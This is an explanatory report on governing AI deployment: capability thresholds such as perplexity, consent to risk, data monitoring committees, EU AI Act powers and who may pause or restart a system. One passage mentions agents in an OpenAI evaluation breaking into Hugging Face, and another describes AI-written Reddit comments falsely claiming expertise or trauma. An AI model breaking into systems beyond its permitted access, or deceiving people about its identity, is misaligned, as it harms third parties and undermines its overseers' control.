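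If a developer produces such a model every 120 days, a 90-day wait leaves each model only 30 days to help build its successor, while a 14-day wait leaves 106. If the developer speeds up to one model every 90 days, the longer wait leaves no time for this use and the shorter one leaves 76 days. A fixed waiting period therefore becomes stricter as development accelerates, which is when researchers are most likely to fall behind. Anthropic's trial version would constrain a developer very little at either speed.

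A waiting period is also easier to enforce than a promise to be careful, because an inspector with access to a company's records can check a date. But it would give nobody a reason to stop at the end of the 90 days unless the researchers or the agency had found a problem.

### Measuring capability by perplexity

Altman and Brockman suggest basing capability thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over N pieces is

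exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N).

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going below it.

Perplexity can fall steadily as models improve, while a test with right and wrong answers stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies, InfoCom reports. One reason is that companies divide text differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the log probabilities add up to −3,000 for both. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 pieces, its model's perplexity is about 20. If the other divides it into 1,300, its model's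 perplexity is about 10, and that model would appear far more capable. A common standard would have to fix both the text and the way of counting.

Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing the threshold, unless the other evaluations detected the change. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures over time, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Amodei nonetheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

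### Limits that can move

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Pachocki had called on 22 November for developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring they would need before crossing each threshold. Such an agreement would be the most useful part of OpenAI's plan, because a developer would know, before it had a finished model to sell, what it had to show. OpenAI hasn't yet specified how reliable the monitoring must be. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

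OpenAI gives two reasons for changing the limits on superintelligence, and both would loosen them: growing confidence in safety techniques and growing human capabilities. It doesn't name any discovery that would tighten them, such as a failure that monitoring had missed. If human capabilities include what people can do with AI tools, each new model might help justify looser limits for the next.

Some critics want a fixed limit. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, and Casar responded to Amodei that slowing development is not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would not rely on limits that companies can loosen themselves, but someone would still have to define which systems it covers. That requires measures of capability that the developers have yet to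 agree on.

thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they would have much force. Developers already test their models and publish reports on risk, and he thinks a company that wanted to could satisfy a reporting requirement without revealing much. His objection applies less to a waiting period than to a risk assessment, which a company can complete on time and still do badly.

Both proposals mainly concern how capable a model may become before its developer must provide more evidence of safety, so they would do little about a model that injured its users but fell below the capability threshold. For harm in use, Amodei would also require companies to disclose serious incidents and would keep existing civil liability, even for companies that complied with the new law. Liability makes it more expensive to leave a harmful system running, but only when someone notices the harm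 and can trace it to the company.

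## Who may impose the harm and who decides to stop

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves how much risk to impose on other people. Medical researchers, by contrast, normally need the agreement of the people they experiment on, an ethics board reviews the study, and in many large trials a separate committee watches for harm. If releasing an AI system to learn from it is also an experiment, its developer may owe the public similar protections.

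### Deployment as an experiment on the public

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger describe engineering as social experimentation in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983. In a passage quoted in *Entering the Social Experiment* (Fisher and Lightner, 2009), they compare engineering to drug testing because the experiment "is performed on persons, not on inanimate objects". They conclude that engineers should inform the people affected and respect their right to decide whether to take part.

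Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience using it to judge its risks and benefits. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. The label matters when deciding whether to stop because, as *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* points out, it suggests that someone can cancel or adjust the experiment, or that people can leave it.

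Van de Poel adapted the rules in three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, into 16 conditions for new technologies. The table shows how the conditions most relevant to stopping would apply to a staged release of the health-advice chatbot.

| Condition | How the chatbot's release does |
|---|---|
| Monitoring that respects privacy | Partly meets it. The company can review sessions, but finding unreported injuries means asking users about their health |
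| Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | The company is able to stop if it runs the model itself. Its willingness is doubtful without a stopping rule |
| Containment of risks | Meets it for wrong doses if the company caps the number of users, but not for help with a weapon |
| Deliberate scaling up | Meets it only if the company waits for each stage's results |
| Avoiding lock-in | Fails once clinics close their telephone lines |
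| Clear responsibility for stopping | Unclear if one company makes the model, another sells the chatbot and a hospital uses it |
| Informed subjects who can influence the experiment and withdraw | Users can leave but have little influence. Outsiders have neither option |
| Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | Fails if the company alone decides |
| Protection of vulnerable people | Depends on whether the company can recognise them |
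| Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Fails for outsiders who are harmed and gain nothing |
| Reversible harm, or else compensation | Possible for a broken wrist, but money cannot make good a death |

The release does best on the technical conditions and worst on those about the rights of the people exposed. Van de Poel says a strong moral reason can override any of the conditions. Failing one therefore doesn't automatically require a pause. But a company could decide in advance to pause if a condition is no longer met. For example, it could stop adding users if so many clinics closed their telephone lines that the chatbot would soon be impossible to withdraw, even if nobody had been injured.

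### Who has agreed to the risk

Under the consent argument, a company may expose someone to risk for the sake of other people's learning only if that person agrees or shares in the benefit. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefits to society. If one person in 100,000 would refuse, a city of a million would have about ten refusals, and the chance that everyone agreed would be less than 1 in 20,000.

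Martin and Schinzinger proposed a substitute for individual consent when engineers can't identify everyone affected. Engineers would publish the information that a rational person would need, and a group with similar interests and exposure would consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel objects that they don't say whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, one member can still veto, and if a majority is enough, he doubts that this is still informed consent. He prefers approval by a democratic body, with separate protections so that the majority can't sacrifice a few people for its own benefit.

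Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, similarly recommends a more extensive procedure for technology than for medicine, but with less power for each individual to decide. Patients seldom question medicine's purpose, whereas people often doubt that they need a new technology. Opponents of 3G phone masts, for example, called them "games-antennas for addicted consumers". A health-advice chatbot may benefit from people's trust in medicine, although it is a commercial product. Asveld also cites research on biobanks, which store tissue and DNA, in which several people said they would be less willing to donate to a company.

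The consent argument fits **paying users** best, because they choose the service, benefit from it and can leave. Their consent is still weak if they don't know the risk, and van de Poel points out that the necessary information sometimes doesn't exist for experimental technology. The company can at least tell them how uncertain it is. After 600,000 sessions without a serious injury, it could say that the rate of serious injury is probably below five per million sessions and that slower harms might not have appeared yet.

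This information also limits what users have agreed to. A patient who accepted a risk of up to five injuries per million sessions has not accepted ten, so if an update doubles the rate, the company should pause or ask its users again. Employees are in a weaker position than customers when their employer adopts an AI system, because they may lose their jobs if they refuse to use it. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work.

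**Users in crisis or under age** may be unable to give meaningful consent. Someone who opens a chatbot because he is thinking of killing himself is in no state to weigh its error rate. Van de Poel's framework allows for excluding vulnerable people, giving them extra protection, or making sure that they particularly benefit. Excluding them could do harm if the chatbot dissuades more people from suicide than it encourages, and nobody yet knows whether it does.

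Children can't accept the uncertainty on their own behalf, so the company should require better evidence that the chatbot helps them. The same inconclusive data could justify keeping the service open to informed adults while restricting it for children. For example, the chatbot could stop discussing methods of self-harm with children and connect them to a human counsellor, rather than blocking them completely.

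An AI system may harm people who neither agreed to its use nor benefit from it. Agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part, and children getting off school buses in Austin faced risks from robotaxis they had not chosen to use. Similarly, in *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, Singh asks what researchers owe people whom a field trial of genetically altered mosquitoes could affect but whose consent they don't seek.

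Some harms fall on a whole community. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses AI-written comments from an unauthorised experiment on a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions. The experimenters didn't tell members that AI had written the comments, some of which claimed professional expertise or a history of trauma. The experiment ended amid objections to the lack of consent. The paper suggests that rules based on individual consent can miss harm to a community. A member who never read any of the comments might still trust the forum less afterwards.

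Outsiders have the strongest claim to a low threshold for pausing, much as the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets a stricter risk limit for the public than for workers. They also need a way to trigger a pause, which the Austin school district did not have.

### The comparison with cars and medicines

Defenders of learning by deployment can reply that societies impose risks on people all the time. Nobody asks pedestrians to approve each passing car, and vaccines go on sale before anyone knows every rare side effect. Requiring consent for every risk would stop many activities besides AI deployment.

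The reply is correct about consent, but cars and medicines come with other protections. Drivers generally need a licence and insurance, and a court can make them pay for injuries they cause. Drug companies need approval from a regulator, which can later restrict the product. Newman and colleagues note that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety. They also doubt that cross-industry AI bodies can count as independent while leading developers provide nearly all their funding.

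These protections can partly replace one another. Governments shielded COVID-19 vaccine manufacturers from many legal claims, but public officials could still pause a vaccine and did. An AI developer that wants similar protection from lawsuits should therefore expect stronger outside control.

Requiring compensation is also a way to test whether the benefits are worth the harm. Suppose the chatbot company pays £100,000 for each serious injury. At five injuries per million sessions, the payments come to £500,000, or 50p a session. If users wouldn't pay 50p more for the service, it may be worth less to them than the harm it does. If the injury rate doubles, the cost rises to £1 a session, which gives the company a financial reason to investigate.

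Compensation works only for harms that someone can trace to the chatbot and put a price on, so it can't cover an engineered pandemic. Paying for injuries also doesn't entitle a company to cause avoidable ones, because the ALARP rule still requires it to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable.

### When a few people bear the harm

A low average rate can hide a transfer of risk from most users to a few. The chatbot causes five serious injuries per million sessions and prevents eight, so on average it does more good than harm. But suppose all five injuries happen to patients with complicated prescriptions, who account for a tenth of sessions, while everyone benefits equally.

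| Users | Share of sessions | Injuries caused per million of their sessions | Injuries prevented per million of their sessions | Net effect per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with complicated prescriptions | 10% | 50 | 8 | 42 more |
| Everyone else | 90% | 0 | 8 | 8 fewer |
| All users | 100% | 5 | 8 | 3 fewer |

If the injuries struck at random, every user would be safer with the chatbot than without it, so each would have a reason to accept it beforehand. Someone who was then injured would deserve compensation, but she couldn't say that the company had sacrificed her for other people. The patients with complicated prescriptions can make that complaint, because using the chatbot makes them less safe from the start and they don't share in other people's gains.

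In this example the company can protect both groups by closing the service only to the patients at risk. That avoids all five injuries and gives up only 0.8 of the eight the service was preventing. The company therefore can't use the average to justify leaving the service open to everyone.

The choice is harder if the company knows that some users are at much higher risk but can't tell which ones. Someone who cares only about total injuries would keep the service running, because closing it would mean three more injuries per million sessions. That seems right as a temporary policy if the company warns users and keeps trying to identify the people at risk. Otherwise, it could avoid protecting them by not collecting the data that would reveal who they are. The company's duties to those users therefore include using statistical methods to find a harmed minority.

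### How data monitoring committees work

In clinical trials, a data monitoring committee watches for signs that the trial should stop early. An outside group advising America's National Institutes of Health proposed such formal committees in 1967. According to the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), it did so because people closely involved in a trial may be unable to judge its early results objectively.

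The trial's sponsor, often a drug company, usually appoints the data monitoring committee or leaves this to the steering committee that runs the trial. Most members are doctors who specialise in the relevant field, and at least one is a statistician. A high-risk trial may add an ethicist, and some committees include a person with the disease or a close relative of one. CTTI's *Data Monitoring Committees*, a set of recommendations for clinical trials, says members should be independent of the sponsor and have enough resources to do the job.

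The committee sees the results for each treatment group while the trial is still running, but the people managing the trial generally should not. According to Clinical Leader (2024), a trade publication, the FDA's draft revision says steering committees should never know the outcomes by group. A separate committee may decide whether each reported heart attack or death meets the trial's definition, usually without knowing which treatment the patient received.

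After each review, the committee advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor can reject this advice but would find it hard to hide. Researchers must tell the ethics boards at their hospitals about significant new information, which may include the committee's recommendation, and the FDA says a board may act on it. A sponsor that ignored a warning could therefore still face objections from several hospitals.

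FDA rules require a data monitoring committee only for emergency research that is exempt from the usual consent requirement. The FDA recommends one for some other trials, such as those that compare death rates or involve fragile patients. American regulators therefore require independent monitoring where patients can't speak for themselves. A chatbot user in crisis and most outsiders are in the same position.

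An AI company could borrow parts of this system. A committee with a doctor, a statistician and a patient could review injuries linked to the chatbot, by version and by type of user. The FDA suggests that short trials include "pauses" so that their committees can review the data before the next group of patients enrols. A company releasing a chatbot in stages could likewise stop adding users at the end of each stage until its committee had reported.

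The rule about who sees the results could also protect the threshold. The FDA says that people who don't know the interim results should decide on most changes to what a trial measures. Whoever revises the threshold for pausing the chatbot, or the definition of a serious injury, should not know how close the company is to having to pause. Engineers still need to read the conversations that led to injuries, so other people would have to set the limits.

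Non-binding advice would probably have less influence in an AI company than in a drug trial. A drug company usually needs the FDA's approval later, so it has a strong reason to keep its trial credible, but the chatbot is already on sale. One remedy would be to require the AI company to publish, within a few days, any recommendation to pause that it rejects, along with its reasons.

### Boards, embedded evaluators and public powers

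A developer's board can immediately halt any of the company's systems, and it has better access to information than any outsider. But its members are responsible for the company's success, and they depend on what executives tell them. An internal safety committee has similar limits.

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them in September 2026, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. They could detect problems sooner, since they would not have to wait months for a company to announce a break-in. But they can only report what they find unless the company or a law gives them the power to stop a system. A company that admitted them voluntarily might also send them away later.

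The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model and demand access to it under Article 92. It can also ask a provider, under Article 93, to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

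A fine of 3% of annual sales equals about 11 days' sales. A company that expected to lose a month's sales in a recall might therefore find it cheaper to pay the fine, if it ignored the damage to its reputation and the risk of further action. The Commission may also begin with a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which could take too long if a fault is doing harm quickly. These powers concern models, so if a hospital supplier builds a chatbot on someone else's model and the fault is in the chatbot, national authorities would normally deal with it.

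The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, gives no one comparable power. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the Associated Press reported that it is voluntary. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but someone still has to decide how much harm those procedures may allow.

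| Who might decide | What they can see | What they can do about a running system |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's board | Whatever staff report or the board requests | Stop it immediately |
| Data monitoring committee, if a developer adopted one | Injuries by version and type of user | Recommend a pause |
| Embedded evaluators | Work inside the company, as far as it gives them access | Report a danger |
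| European Commission | Information and model access that it can demand by law | Require restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Internal controls | Report, with no legal power to stop the system |

In this comparison, the people who can stop a system immediately have the most to lose from stopping it. The Commission is more independent but slower, and the evaluators and auditors depend on someone else to stop it.

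### What experts think about who should set thresholds

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set the limits. The researchers, based at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 379 people, and 166 responded in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), though not everyone rated all of them.

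| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (+1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (+1.44). They preferred accredited outside assessors (+1.28) to companies (+0.79) for checking whether a system has crossed a threshold. Participants from the private sector agreed much less (+0.50) than the others (+1.33) that a company that crosses a capability threshold should notify an independent public body.

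The survey is good evidence that experts distrust self-regulation, but weaker evidence that panels would work. Experts can easily support a panel that includes everyone because the statement doesn't specify who prevails when panel members disagree. Most invitees belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The experts were also evenly balanced (0.00) on whether crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule such as a ban on deployment, mainly because they considered risk estimates unreliable.

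Some participants doubted that the public knows enough to contribute. Asveld's distinction between estimating a risk and judging whether it is worth taking partly resolves this doubt. A statistician can estimate better than a patient how often the chatbot gives a wrong dose. But whether quicker advice justifies five injuries per million sessions is a moral question, on which the statistician has no special authority. A panel could leave the estimate mainly to specialists and give patients and outsiders real influence over the limit.

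### Who may stop and who may restart

A broad panel would be too slow to respond to a fault that injures people every day. It could set the threshold and the restart condition in advance and leave the decision to pause to smaller bodies. For example, the company's board, an independent committee and a regulator could each have the power to order a pause alone.

Suppose each of the three would fail to stop a dangerous system in time in 40% of cases. If their failures were independent, all three would fail in only 6.4% of cases. But there would also be more false alarms. If each had a 5% chance a year of pausing a tolerable system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 14%. In practice, all three would rely on much of the same data and often make the same mistakes, so the fall in missed dangers and the rise in false alarms would both be smaller.

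A time limit would make those false alarms less disruptive. For example, a pause ordered by one body could end after two weeks unless a second body confirmed it. If a pause would endanger patients, the three bodies could use a narrower restriction, such as blocking questions about doses.

Restarting after a confirmed pause should require more agreement than stopping, because the company has the strongest interest in resuming and the most control over the evidence. Its engineers would still design the repair and run most of the tests, but the independent committee would decide whether the results met the restart condition that the panel had set before anyone knew what the fault would be.
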